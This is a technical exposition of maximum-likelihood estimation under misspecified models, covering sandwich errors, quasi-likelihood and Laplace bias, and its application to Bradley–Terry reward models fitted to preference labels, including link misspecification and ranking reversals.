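For the Laplace likelihood at unit scale, the score is $+1$ or $-1$, so $B = 1$. The log-likelihood has a corner where its second derivative does not exist, but the average score is smooth. Its slope at the median gives $A = 2f(0)$, where $f(0)$ is the height of the true error density at the median. The sandwich is then $1/(4f(0)^2)$, the same large-sample variance that Jordan and Mania give for the median.

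The theory needs a unique pseudo-true value and an invertible $A$. *Robust Universal Inference For Misspecified Models* (Park, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2025) gives an example where both conditions fail. It fits a mixture of two geometric distributions to counts from a negative binomial distribution with mean 4 and variance 18. The best approximation is a single geometric distribution, which the mixture reproduces by making its two components identical. Every mixing weight then fits equally well, so $A$ is singular and the sandwich formula does not apply to the weights. Neural reward models have the same problem because many settings of the parameters $\theta$ give identical scores. For these models, the theory applies at best to quantities that the data determine, such as reward gaps.

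### A correct limit with the wrong error bars

Sometimes the pseudo-true value is the quantity we want, and only the stated uncertainty is wrong. Suppose the analyst assumes Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1 gram when the true value is 2 grams. The estimate is still the average, which converges to the true weight $m$. Here $A = 1$ and $B = 4$, so the variance is $4/n$ rather than the $1/n$ the model implies. A nominal 95% confidence interval therefore contains the true weight only 67% of the time. Using the sandwich variance corrects the interval without changing the estimate.

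Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) works through the case of fitting an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda$ to positive data such as waiting times. The estimate of $\lambda$ is $1/\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the sample mean, and it converges to one over the true mean for any distribution with that mean. The model implies a standard error of $1/(\bar y\sqrt n)$, while the sandwich estimator gives $S/(\bar y^2\sqrt n)$, where $S$ is the sample standard deviation. The two agree when $S$ equals $\bar y$, which is roughly true for exponential data. If $S$ is half of $\bar y$, the model's standard error is twice as large as it should be.

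In linear regression, the most common flaw in the noise model is ignoring heteroskedasticity, meaning noise whose spread changes with the inputs. White (1980), in *A Heteroskedasticity-Consistent Covariance Matrix Estimator and a Direct Test for Heteroskedasticity*, showed how to get valid large-sample error bars for least squares without modelling how the spread changes.

The expression for $B$ above also assumes independent observations. If a data-entry fault recorded every label five times, the standard errors would be too small by a factor of $\sqrt5$. Econometricians handle dependence within known groups by summing the scores in each group before squaring them. The same correction suits preference labels grouped by ranking or annotator, if the dataset has many groups.

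Even so, the sandwich has limited use. David Freedman, in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* (2012), notes that if the model is nearly correct, the usual standard errors are too, so the sandwich is unlikely to help much. If the model is badly wrong, the sandwich describes the scatter of the estimate around $\theta^*$, but a narrow, valid interval around $\theta^*$ doesn't help someone who wanted to estimate a different quantity.

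### Why the Gaussian likelihood still finds the mean

Least squares has a correct limit under many kinds of noise because the Gaussian density belongs to the linear exponential family. This family consists of the densities

$$q(y;\mu) = \exp\big(a(\mu) + h(y) + c(\mu)\,y\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of $y$. The Gaussian with fixed variance has this form, and so do the Poisson, exponential and Bernoulli distributions. The score with respect to $\mu$ is $a'(\mu) + c'(\mu)\,y$. Under the model itself the score averages zero and $y$ averages $\mu$, so $a'(\mu) = -c'(\mu)\,\mu$, and the score simplifies to $c'(\mu)(y - \mu)$.

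In a regression the mean is a function $\mu(x,\theta)$ of the inputs, and the chain rule gives

$$g = c'\big(\mu(x,\theta)\big)\,\big(y - \mu(x,\theta)\big)\,\frac{\partial\mu(x,\theta)}{\partial\theta}.$$

Suppose the mean function is right, so that $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x] = \mu(x,\theta_0)$ for some $\theta_0$. At $\theta_0$ the middle factor averages zero for every $x$, and so does the score, however skewed, heavy-tailed or uneven the noise is. The estimate therefore converges to $\theta_0$ under the usual regularity conditions. Christian Gouriéroux, Alain Monfort and Alain Trognon proved this in 1984. They also proved a converse, that if maximizing a likelihood recovers the mean under every true distribution, the likelihood must come from this family.

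*Mind the second gap* (Burke, Pozzoli et al., 2026) simulates data from LISA, a planned space-based gravitational-wave detector whose recordings will have gaps. Smoothing the edges of a gap changes the statistics of the noise, and the standard Gaussian likelihood ignores this change. Without a correction, the estimates for the astrophysical signal stayed unbiased, but the estimated level of one instrumental noise source was off by more than a factor of ten in power. The signal enters the likelihood through the mean, while the noise levels enter through the covariance, which was wrong in the model.

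Preference labels are Bernoulli variables, so the logistic loss also belongs to this family. But the mean of a label is the probability that the annotator prefers the first response, which depends on the link function. If the assumed distribution of the latent noise is wrong, then the link and the mean function are wrong too, and the theorem's one condition fails.

### What skewed noise does to a slope

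The Laplace likelihood lies outside the family. It finds the conditional median, which is harmless if the median and the mean coincide or differ by a constant. The following regression has neither property:

$$y = bx + (1+x)\,u,$$

where $x$ is uniform between 0 and 10 and $u$ is an exponential variable with mean 1, minus 1. The mean of $y$ given $x$ is $bx$. The median of $u$ is $\ln 2 - 1 \approx -0.307$, so the median of $y$ given $x$ is

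$$bx - 0.307\,(1+x) = -0.307 + (b - 0.307)\,x.$$

When an analyst fits a line with a free intercept and slope, least squares converges to an intercept of 0 and a slope of $b$. A Laplace likelihood with constant scale converges to the median line, which has an intercept of $-0.307$ and a slope of $b - 0.307$. For $b = 2$, the two lines predict 20 and 16.6 at $x = 10$.

If the noise were $u$, with the same spread everywhere, the median would be $bx - 0.307$. Only the intercept would shift, so the estimated effect of $x$ would still be correct. The slope is biased only if the noise is skewed and its spread also changes with $x$. The table gives the limits as intercept and slope.

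| True noise | Gaussian likelihood | Laplace likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, constant or changing spread | $0,\; b$ | $0,\; b$ |
| Skewed, constant spread | $0,\; b$ | $-0.307,\; b$ |
| Skewed, spread proportional to $1+x$ | $0,\; b$ | $-0.307,\; b-0.307$ |

The least squares error bars in the last row are still wrong. The textbook formula assumes constant spread, so it gives a standard error that is 7% too small for the slope and about 50% too large for the intercept. The sandwich estimator corrects both.

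The Laplace slope has a smaller sandwich variance than the least-squares slope, about $3.5/n$ against $6.1/n$, but it converges to $b - 0.307$ instead of $b$. With 1,000 observations, a correctly computed 95% interval extends 0.12 on either side of an estimate near that limit and almost never contains $b$. The bias matters more as the dataset grows, because the scatter shrinks and the bias does not. By these large-sample formulas, which are rough for so few data, the Laplace slope has the smaller mean squared error up to about 28 observations.

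### Symmetry or an added location parameter

Steigerwald and Newey (1997), in *Asymptotic Bias for Quasi-Maximum-Likelihood Estimators in Conditional Heteroskedasticity Models*, showed when a non-Gaussian likelihood avoids this problem. They studied models in which both the mean and the spread depend on past data or other inputs, as analysts assume for financial returns. A non-Gaussian likelihood identifies the true conditional mean and the relative scales if the conditional mean is zero throughout, or if a symmetry condition holds. Symmetry helps because the pull $\psi$ of a symmetric assumed density is odd, meaning that $\psi(-t) = -\psi(t)$. If the true noise is also symmetric, positive and negative pulls of each size are equally likely, so they cancel at the true mean.

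Without symmetry, Steigerwald and Newey add a parameter for the location of the noise distribution. In the example above, suppose the analyst knows that the spread is proportional to $1+x$ and that the mean line passes through the origin. The analyst then fits

$$y = bx + k(1+x) + (1+x)\,v$$

with a Laplace distribution for $v$. The new parameter $k$ converges to $-0.307$ and the slope to $b$. The repair depends on both pieces of knowledge. If the mean line also has a free intercept, the model contains the terms $1$, $x$ and $1+x$, the last of which is the sum of the first two, and no amount of data can separate $b$ from $k$.

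When the noise is symmetric, the extra parameter is unnecessary and can make the estimates less precise. Steigerwald and Newey find no such loss of precision for the variance parameters of a GARCH process, a standard model of financial volatility in which today's variance depends on earlier shocks and variances. In *Consistent Pseudo-Maximum Likelihood Estimators and Groups of Transformations*, Gouriéroux, Monfort and Zakoïan generalise the approach by adding more parameters, so that maximising a misspecified likelihood consistently estimates certain functions of the original ones. The analyst has to check that these functions include the quantity of interest.

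### Learning the noise model from the data

One way to try to avoid the problem is to estimate the noise distribution along with the other parameters. The simplest version is a Student-t likelihood with estimated degrees of freedom, which several commercial statistics packages offer. In *Consistent non-Gaussian pseudo maximum likelihood estimators*, Fiorentini and Sentana (2019) determine which parameters this fit recovers when the true distribution is not a Student-t. They assume that the formulas for the mean and variance are correct, and that the noise, once divided by its scale, has the same distribution for every observation.

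If the true noise is symmetric (spherically symmetric, when there are several outcomes), every parameter estimate is consistent except that of the overall scale. For example, when a Laplace distribution is fitted to Gaussian noise, its scale converges to the average absolute error, about 0.80 standard deviations, which makes the fitted distribution's standard deviation 13% larger than the true one. If the noise is skewed, the location estimate is inconsistent too, as in the regression example. With $N$ outcomes, the number of inconsistent estimates then rises from one to $N(N+3)/2$, which is two for a single outcome and 65 for ten.

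Fiorentini and Sentana propose a two-step remedy. The analyst first fits the non-Gaussian likelihood and keeps only the parameter estimates that are consistent. The analyst then replaces the discarded location and scale estimates with the ordinary mean and covariance of the standardised residuals. Fixing the overall scale at its true value before the first step would generally make the other estimates inconsistent, because the scale parameter has to be free to absorb the misfit.

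The Student-t fit can still estimate the regression coefficients with less variance than the Gaussian fit. When the true noise was a particular mixture of two normals, its variance was 54% of the Gaussian fit's with two outcomes and 44% with a hundred. If the true tails are no heavier than the Gaussian's, as measured by the fourth moment, the estimated degrees of freedom go to infinity, and the Student-t fit is consistent because the Gaussian fit is.

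#### Mixtures of normals

A mixture of normals is more flexible than a Student-t distribution and can represent skewed noise. It also has a useful property in the weighing problem. Let $r_{ik}$ be the fitted probability that reading $i$ came from component $k$. At an interior maximum of the likelihood, the weight of component $k$ is $\pi_k = \frac1n\sum_i r_{ik}$ and its mean is $\mu_k = \sum_i r_{ik}\,y_i / \sum_i r_{ik}$. The mean of the whole mixture is then

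$$\sum_k \pi_k\mu_k = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,y_i = \frac1n\sum_i y_i,$$

because the probabilities for each reading sum to 1. The same algebra makes the mixture's variance equal to the sample variance. The fitted mean and variance are therefore consistent for any true distribution whose variance is finite, even if the number of components is wrong.

In a regression, the mixture can absorb the location and scale that a Student-t fit gets wrong, so this restores consistency for all the parameters. But the noise must still have the same shape at every $x$ after scaling. A single mixture with constant spread would not generally recover $b$ in the example above. Fitting also needs a lower limit on the component variances, because the likelihood grows without bound as one component shrinks onto a single reading.

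The property concerns the mixture as a whole, and the estimated means of its components are far more sensitive to a wrong noise variance. Serov, Balanov and Bendory (2026), in *The Interplay of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Variance Misspecification in Gaussian Mixtures*, study how these means are estimated when the noise variance is fixed at a wrong value. Suppose there are two groups centred at $-d$ and $d$, with noise variance $s_0^2$ and an assumed variance of $s^2$. The data have total variance $s_0^2 + d^2$. If $s^2$ exceeds this total, a single Gaussian at the midpoint is already wider than the data. Separating the centres then does not increase the likelihood, so both estimated means collapse to the midpoint. Serov and colleagues give the threshold as $s^2/s_0^2 > 1 + \mathrm{SNR}$, where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR is $d^2/s_0^2$ in this example. At an SNR of 0.1, the two estimated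 means coincide once the assumed variance is more than 10% too large.

Assuming too small a variance displaces the means instead, and the displacement grows as the signal weakens. If the assumed variance is zero, the method becomes k-means clustering, which assigns each observation entirely to its nearest centre. In one simulation, Serov and colleagues generated 10 million noisy images of two portraits at an SNR of one in a million. Maximum likelihood with the correct variance recovered both portraits, while k-means returned images resembling noise. At a high SNR, a wrong variance makes little difference.

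#### Networks that predict their own variance

A neural network can output a mean $m(x)$ and a variance $s^2(x)$ for each input. The usual training loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood,

$$\frac{1}{2}\log s^2(x) + \frac{\big(y - m(x)\big)^2}{2s^2(x)}.$$

In theory, this works for any noise with finite variance. For a fixed input, the expected loss is smallest when $m(x)$ is the true conditional mean and $s^2(x)$ is the true conditional variance. If the network can represent the true mean, the optimal mean stays the same even when the variance is wrong.

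Training may fail to reach that optimum. The pull of one observation on the predicted mean is $(y - m)/s^2$. Early in training, the network fits some regions badly and can lower its loss there by predicting a large variance. If the residual is 3, raising the predicted variance from 1 to 9 reduces the pull from 3 to 1/3. The worse the fit, the weaker the correction becomes, so the network may treat learnable structure as noise.

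Maximilian Seitzer and colleagues described this failure in 2022. They proposed multiplying each observation's loss by a power of the predicted variance, which the training algorithm treats as a constant. With a power of 1, the gradient for the mean is that of ordinary least squares, and a power of one half is a compromise between least squares and maximum likelihood. In 2023 Andrew Stirn and colleagues trained the mean with the least-squares gradient and stopped the variance output from altering the layers that the two outputs share. Both remedies change only how much weight each input gets, so the correct mean remains the optimum for a sufficiently flexible network. If the network cannot represent that mean, the weighting determines which inputs it fits best.

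### When tiny contamination moves the limit

The pseudo-true value can be a poor target. KL divergence averages a log ratio that may be enormous for rare observations, so a change in the true distribution too small to notice can move the pseudo-true value a long way. Park and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian location model and data that are standard normal except for a tiny fraction $\epsilon$ located near a distant point $a$. The pseudo-true value is the mean, $\epsilon a$. If $\epsilon$ is 1 in 100,000 and $a$ is 10 million, the pseudo-true value is 100. But a sample of 1,000 readings has a 99% chance of containing no contaminated readings, in which case its average will usually lie within about 0.06 of zero.

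In principle, the sandwich formula allows for this, since it gives the average a standard deviation of about 1,000 when computed from the true distribution. But the analyst has to estimate $B$ from the same clean sample, and gets about 0.03. Universal inference, a method that gives valid confidence sets for any sample size when the model is correct, also fails. It fits the model to half the data and keeps every parameter value whose likelihood on the other half is high enough. Park and colleagues prove that this set misses the KL projection far more often than its nominal error rate allows.

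The same problem can arise with binary data. Suppose a model allows only 0 and ½ as the probability of a 1, and the true probability is one in a million. The value 0 fits nearly every dataset perfectly, but it makes a 1 impossible, so its KL divergence from the truth is infinite. The projection is therefore ½. Park and colleagues also give an example without infinite ratios, in which the model allows ¼ and ¾ and the truth is very slightly above ½. The projection is ¾, yet about half of all samples favour ¼.

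They suggest aiming at a different projection, such as the one that minimises the Hellinger distance

$$H(p,q) = \left(\frac{1}{2}\int\left(\sqrt{p(y)} - \sqrt{q(y)}\right)^2 dy\right)^{1/2}.$$

The Hellinger distance never exceeds 1, and a rare cluster of readings changes it only slightly, no matter how far away the cluster is. In the Gaussian example, the Hellinger projection approaches the clean distribution as $\epsilon$ shrinks.

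That stability is desirable if the distant readings are errors, but if they are real, it can put the estimate far from the true mean. Suppose each of an insurer's policies costs it nothing in most years but ten million in one year out of 100,000. The average cost is 100 per policy per year. The Hellinger projection would put it near zero, and the average over 1,000 claim-free policies would be zero.

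## Fitting Bradley–Terry when the true link is not logistic

A preference label is a Bernoulli variable, so its probability determines its whole distribution. The likelihood, and the error bars computed from it, can therefore be wrong only if the model gives the wrong probability for some pairs or the labels are not independent. A wrong probability function changes the value the estimate converges to, while dependence alone affects only the error bars.

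### Errors that cancel within a pair

In the regression example, skewed noise biased the slope of a Laplace fit. Skewness does much less harm in comparisons. Suppose the latent noise terms $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are independent draws from the same skewed distribution. Exchanging them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$ has the same distribution as $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$, and the difference is symmetric around zero. The Gumbel distribution is itself skewed, yet it produces the symmetric logistic link. The exponential noise of the regression example produces a Laplace-distributed difference, with link

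$$F(\Delta) = 1 - \tfrac12 e^{-\Delta} \quad\text{for } \Delta \ge 0.$$

When two responses have the same noise distribution, each wins half the time if they are equally good, and the better one wins more than half the time if they are not, however skewed the noise is. If one response's valuations are noisier than the other's, skewness can systematically favour one of them.

Anything that raises both valuations equally also cancels, such as an annotator's good mood or a prompt that attracts high ratings. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this cancellation helps when annotators or programs supply numerical ratings. An analyst can then regress either the ratings themselves (the pointwise method) or the difference between two ratings for the same prompt (the pairwise method). The average rating is $f(x,y) + b(x)$, where the model can represent $f$ but perhaps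 not the prompt effect $b$. The pointwise method has to fit $b$ too, which may distort its estimate of $f$. In the pairwise method $b(x)$ cancels, and the error bound the paper proves for this method has no misspecification term.

Differencing also discards the level of the ratings, which is useful information when the model is right. In a synthetic test with 200 prompts and eight responses each, Lee and colleagues varied the size of $b$ and how often the responses to a prompt differed in true value. With $b = 0$, the pointwise method chose better responses in every run in which such differences could occur. When these differences were rare, the pairwise method did better only when $b$ was large enough.

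Lee and colleagues ran a larger test on 1,000 prompts, each with 1,000 responses from a small Llama model. The ratings came from three existing reward models, used one at a time. Each method fitted a linear scorer to fixed embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent text internally. The test measured regret, the reward lost by choosing the response the scorer ranked highest instead of the best one. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, the pairwise method had lower regret under all three reward models. At 512 responses, its regret was lower by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%.

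The theory covers squared differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss. Whatever a prompt adds to the valuations still cancels exactly in Bradley–Terry, because the loss contains only reward gaps. But a prompt that makes judgements noisier divides the gap by a larger number, and subtraction does not remove this effect.

### The loss as a projection

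The shape of the link does not cancel either. To see what the fit converges to when the shape is wrong, take one prompt and number its responses. Let $p_{ij}$ be the true probability that annotators prefer response $i$ to response $j$, and $w_{ij}$ the share of comparisons that involve this pair. Some labels favour $i$ and the rest favour $j$, so the expected loss from one comparison of the pair is

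$$-p_{ij}\log\sigma(\Delta_{ij}) - (1-p_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_{ij})\big),$$

where $\Delta_{ij}$ is the fitted gap. As with any likelihood, this is a constant plus a KL divergence, here between two Bernoulli distributions. Summing over pairs gives

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{constant} + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(p_{ij})\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\sigma(\Delta_{ij}))\big).$$

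*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this decomposition for any distribution of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry fit is thus the KL projection of the true preference probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compare it, so pairs they never compare have no weight.

The projection reproduces the true probabilities when some set of rewards can. According to Pukdee and colleagues, this is possible exactly when there is a positive function $h$ such that

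$$\frac{P(y \succ y' \mid x)}{P(y' \succ y \mid x)} = \frac{h(x,y)}{h(x,y')}$$

for every pair that occurs in the data. The reward is then $\log h$. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an equivalent test, which is that the log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. If A beats B with odds of 4 to 1 and B beats C with odds of 4 to 1, then A has to beat C with odds of exactly 16 to 1.

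The way a dataset is made can guarantee the condition. Suppose a developer draws the preferred response to each prompt from a distribution $p_+$ and, independently, the rejected one from $p_-$. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry model then fits exactly, with reward $\log(p_+/p_-)$. This reward measures how much more likely a response is under $p_+$ than under $p_-$, which is not necessarily how good the response is. Developers who make a preferred response by editing the rejected one break the independence, and Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a warning that the model may be misspecified. The model could still fit exactly, because independence is sufficient for an exact fit but not necessary.

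Both forms of the condition apply only to pairs that annotators compared. A dataset with a single pair for each prompt contains no cycles, so a model with a separate score for every response could fit any probabilities. A neural network shares its parameters across prompts, so it can't fit each pair's probability independently. The assumed link then determines how it combines evidence from different comparisons.

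#### A test with known probabilities

Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection on synthetic data, where they knew the true rewards. They used 16 items, each used as both a prompt and a possible response, with rewards between $-1$ and 1. One set of labels followed the Bradley–Terry model. For the other, they picked triples of responses and made A beat B, B beat C and C beat A slightly more or less often than the model allows. They then trained a small network on samples of increasing size from each set.

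The table gives averages over five runs. The score error is the root-mean-square distance from the projection, and the probability error is the mean absolute error in the predicted preference probabilities.

| Comparisons | Score error, Bradley–Terry data | Score error, other data | Probability error, Bradley–Terry data | Probability error, other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
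| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The scores approached the same target in both cases and were still getting closer at the largest sample size. But with 131,072 comparisons, the error in the predicted probabilities was more than twice as large on the cyclic data, because no set of scores can represent a cycle.

The experiment confirms that the estimate converges to the projection, but it cannot establish that the projection is a good estimate of the rewards. Pukdee and colleagues chose the cycles so that each response gained as many wins against one rival as it lost to another, which leaves the projection exactly at the original rewards. A wrong link does not guarantee this balance, so the projection may differ from the true rewards.

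### A reversal with unlimited data

Suppose the true link is a straight line,

$$F(\Delta) = 0.5 + 0.2\,\Delta,$$

for gaps of up to 2.5 in either direction. Economists call this the linear probability model, and *Limited Dependent Variables* lists it with the logistic and the normal curve as the three common choices. Here it means that the noise difference $\varepsilon' - \varepsilon$ is uniform between $-2.5$ and 2.5.

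Four responses to one prompt have true rewards of 0 for C, 1.1 for D, 2.0 for A and 2.1 for B. Annotators compare only three of the six pairs, but they compare each of the three infinitely many times, so the preference probabilities for those pairs are known exactly.

| Comparison | True gap | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 2.0 | 0.90 | 2.20 |
| B over D | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
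| D over C | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a preference equal the reward gap. With C fixed at 0, the model gives A a reward of 2.20 and B a reward of $0.85 + 0.94 = 1.79$, so it ranks A above B, although B is better. It predicts that A beats B 60% of the time, when the true figure is 48%. Because the three compared pairs form no cycle, the fit reproduces all three observed probabilities exactly and the KL divergence is zero, so no test of fit on these comparisons could detect a problem.

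The error arises because log-odds are proportional to the gap only under a logistic link. Under the linear link they grow faster than the gap, so the log-odds for a gap of 2.0 are larger than the log-odds for gaps of 1.0 and 1.1 added together.

Gaussian latent noise has the same effect as the uniform difference, which cannot arise from two independent draws from one distribution. The next table repeats the calculation for four links, again with C at 0.

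| Latent noise | True link for $\Delta \ge 0$ | Fitted A (true 2.0) | Fitted B (true 2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform difference | $0.5 + 0.2\Delta$ | 2.20 | 1.79 |
| Gaussian, $s = 1/\sqrt2$ | $\Phi(\Delta)$ | 3.76 | 3.52 |
| Gumbel | $\sigma(\Delta)$ | 2.00 | 2.10 |
| Exponential | $1 - \frac12 e^{-\Delta}$ | 2.62 | 3.10 |

With exponential noise, the log-odds rise steeply for small gaps and more slowly for large ones, so the error is in the opposite direction. The fitted order happens to be right here, but the fitted gap between A and B is 0.48 instead of 0.1. If annotators compared B with C directly, but A with C only through D, the fit would give A 2.98 and B 2.73, which is again the wrong order.

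The size of the gaps matters as much as the link, because a wrong link distorts the fit when preferences are strong. If all four rewards were a tenth as large, the linear link would give A 0.160 and B 0.168, in the right order and almost the right proportion. Any smooth symmetric link is nearly straight close to zero, so the log-odds there are nearly proportional to the gap.

One response to this problem is to estimate the link along with the scores, as *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) does. Another is to change which pairs annotators compare.

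### Comparing every pair equally often

Setting the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the fitted reward $\hat r_i$ to zero gives

$$\sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,\sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \sum_{j \ne i} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of comparisons that the fitted model predicts response $i$ will win, and the right-hand side is the share that response $i$ truly wins. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) calls this the Bradley–Terry balance condition.

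Now let all the weights be equal and let $p_{ij} = F(r_i - r_j)$ for an increasing, symmetric link $F$. Each response would win half its comparisons against itself, so adding ½ to both sides extends the sums to all $j$:

$$\sum_{j} \sigma(\hat r_i - \hat r_j) = \sum_{j} F(r_i - r_j).$$

The sum on the right is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, and the sum on the left is the same increasing function of $\hat r_i$ for every response. A response with a higher true reward therefore gets a higher fitted reward, whatever the link. *Note—Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* makes the corresponding point about sport, where a general class of models ranks contestants by number of wins when every contestant meets every other.

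In the four-response example with the linear link, comparing all six pairs equally often gives fitted rewards of 0 for C, 1.17 for D, 2.03 for A and 2.12 for B, which is the correct order. If annotators add only the missing comparison of A with B, and make it as often as each of the original three, the fit still puts A ahead of B, though only by 0.0003. It also misses all four probabilities by about 0.02, because the four pairs form a cycle and no set of rewards matches all their probabilities under the logistic link, so the fit spreads the error across them.

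The guarantee holds only if a single link applies to every pair. Xing gives an example with three responses, A better than B and B better than C, in which annotators notice some differences more easily than others. The log-odds are $\epsilon$ for A over B, $\epsilon$ for A over C and $5\epsilon$ for B over C, with $\epsilon$ small. The majority prefers the better response in each pair, and annotators compare the three pairs equally often. Yet the fit ranks B above A, at about $3.33\epsilon$ and $2.67\epsilon$ relative to C, because B wins so often against C that it has more total wins than A. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, likewise found that random-utility models fitted by maximum likelihood do not always follow the majority.

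Developers cannot compare all the responses a language model might write, but annotators who rank a small set of them in effect compare every pair in that set. The resulting labels depend on one another, but the projection depends only on the probability for each pair. If these probabilities follow one increasing link, fitting a separate score to each response still ranks the responses correctly. This is not guaranteed when one network is fitted to many prompts.

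A balanced design can protect scores from other wrong assumptions. *Interpretable Feature Discovery* fits scores on many features and assumes that the judge's bias towards one of the two positions is equally strong for every feature. The biases differed significantly, but the design put items in both positions about equally often, and allowing a separate bias for each feature moved the scores by a median of only 1% of their spread.

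Pukdee and colleagues propose the connectivity degree, a measure of how well a set of comparisons constrains the rewards elsewhere. It compares how much two reward functions disagree on the training pairs with how much they disagree on the evaluation pairs, and takes the worst case over all functions the model can represent. When it is low, two functions can agree closely on the training pairs and still rank new responses differently.

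They computed it for four public preference datasets, including UltraFeedback. For each dataset, they trained a linear reward on frozen embeddings of 10,000 pairs and tested it on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, which they had relabelled with an existing reward model.

| Training data | Connectivity ($\times 10^{-4}$) | Average fitted gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
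| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity concentrate on safety, while the test pairs cover general instructions. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that accuracy requires both good coverage and large gaps. Four datasets are weak evidence for that, especially since the best one was tested on pairs similar to its own.

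### When a wrong link changes only the scale

A different set of conditions preserves the order without a balanced design. Suppose the reward is linear in an embedding, $r(x,y) = b \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and let $z = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$ be the difference between the two responses' embeddings. The true gap is then $V = b \cdot z$, and the first response wins with probability $F(V)$. An analyst fits a logistic regression of the labels on $z$.

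*Sufficient Conditions for the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Ruud, 1983) gave conditions under which a discrete-choice model with the wrong noise distribution recovers the coefficients up to a common factor. *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation* (Li and Duan, 1989) extended the result to arbitrary links and to any estimate that minimises a convex loss with a proper minimum. The crucial condition is that the average of the inputs $z$, among pairs with the same true gap $V$, is a linear function of $V$.

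The reason takes only a few lines. The coefficients $b^*$ to which the fit converges satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(F(V) - \sigma(b^* \cdot z)\big)\,z\big] = 0,$$

which is one equation for each coordinate of $z$. Try $b^* = c\,b$ for some number $c$. The inner bracket becomes $F(V) - \sigma(cV)$, which depends on $z$ only through $V$, so $z$ can be replaced by its average given $V$. If the order in which annotators see the two responses is random, $z$ is symmetric around zero, and a linear average must have the form $kV$ for a fixed vector $k$. All the equations then reduce to a single one,

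$$\mathbb{E}\big[\big(F(V) - \sigma(cV)\big)\,V\big] = 0.$$

At $c = 0$ the left-hand side is positive, because $F(V) - \tfrac12$ has the same sign as $V$. As $c$ grows, $\sigma(cV)$ approaches 1 for positive gaps and 0 for negative ones, and the left-hand side becomes negative. Some positive $c$ therefore solves the equation. The loss is convex, so $c\,b$ minimizes it.

If $c$ were negative, the regression would rank all responses backwards. In *Slope Consistency of Quasi-Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, Chang, Park and Yan (2025) point out that neither Ruud nor Li and Duan had proved that $c$ is positive, and give a proof that also covers models with an intercept.

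For example, if $V$ is standard normal and the true link is $\Phi(V)$, as with Gaussian latent noise, then $c$ is about 1.70. The logistic fit makes every gap about 70% too large in the original units but preserves the ranking of all responses, including those that annotators never compared.

Economists often care less about coefficients than about how much changing an input changes the probability of a choice. In simulations, *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* found that assuming the wrong noise distribution did not harm logit estimates of these effects. This is reassuring for predicting choices, but a policy trained on the reward responds to the reward gaps themselves, so the factor $c$ still matters.

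The four-response reversal shows what happens when the condition on the inputs fails. Bradley–Terry with a separate score for each response is a logistic regression with one feature per response, where each comparison has $+1$ for one response and $-1$ for the other. The three true gaps, 2.0, 1.0 and 1.1, are all different, so the gap identifies the comparison, and the average of $z$ given $V$ is the vector for that comparison. For this average to be a linear function of $V$, the three vectors would have to point along one line, and they do not.

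### Whether embedding differences qualify

The condition holds for every direction $b$ if $z$ has an elliptical distribution, meaning its density is constant on ellipsoids, as a Gaussian's is. Randomising the order of the two responses makes the embedding differences symmetric around zero, but symmetry is a much weaker property, and the six possible values of $z$ in the reversal example also have it.

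High dimension may help. Peter Hall and Ker-Chau Li showed in 1993 that, under mild conditions, the average of high-dimensional data given a projection is close to a linear function of that projection for most directions. But the direction that matters for a reward model is the one annotators care about, not a random one, and differences along it may have an obvious structure.

A dataset might mix safety prompts, where one response refuses and the other complies, with ordinary prompts, where the two responses differ in style. If annotators have strong preferences about refusals and weak ones about style, most large gaps come from safety prompts and most small gaps from ordinary ones. The average embedding difference then points towards "refusal" at large gaps and towards "better style" at small ones. Because its direction changes as the gap grows, it is not a linear function of the gap, and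 the logistic fit may get the relative weight of refusals and style wrong.

When the condition holds only approximately, the error in the direction is still small if the departure from linearity is small compared with $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that the regression explains (Duan and Li, 1991, *A Bias Bound for Least Squares Linear Regression*). This requirement is demanding for preference labels, because even with a correct logistic link and standard normal gaps, a linear regression of the labels explains only about 17% of their variance.

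Analysts can check for a violation by sorting the comparisons by fitted gap, averaging the embedding differences within each band, and seeing whether the averages lie along a line. Li and Duan also suggest examining the inputs for elliptical symmetry as a regression diagnostic. Repairing a violation is harder. Chang and colleagues mention weighting the observations so that the inputs resemble a normal distribution, but this requires estimating the inputs' density. The embeddings in the experiment by Lee and colleagues have 3,072 dimensions, far too many to estimate their density from any realistic number of comparisons.

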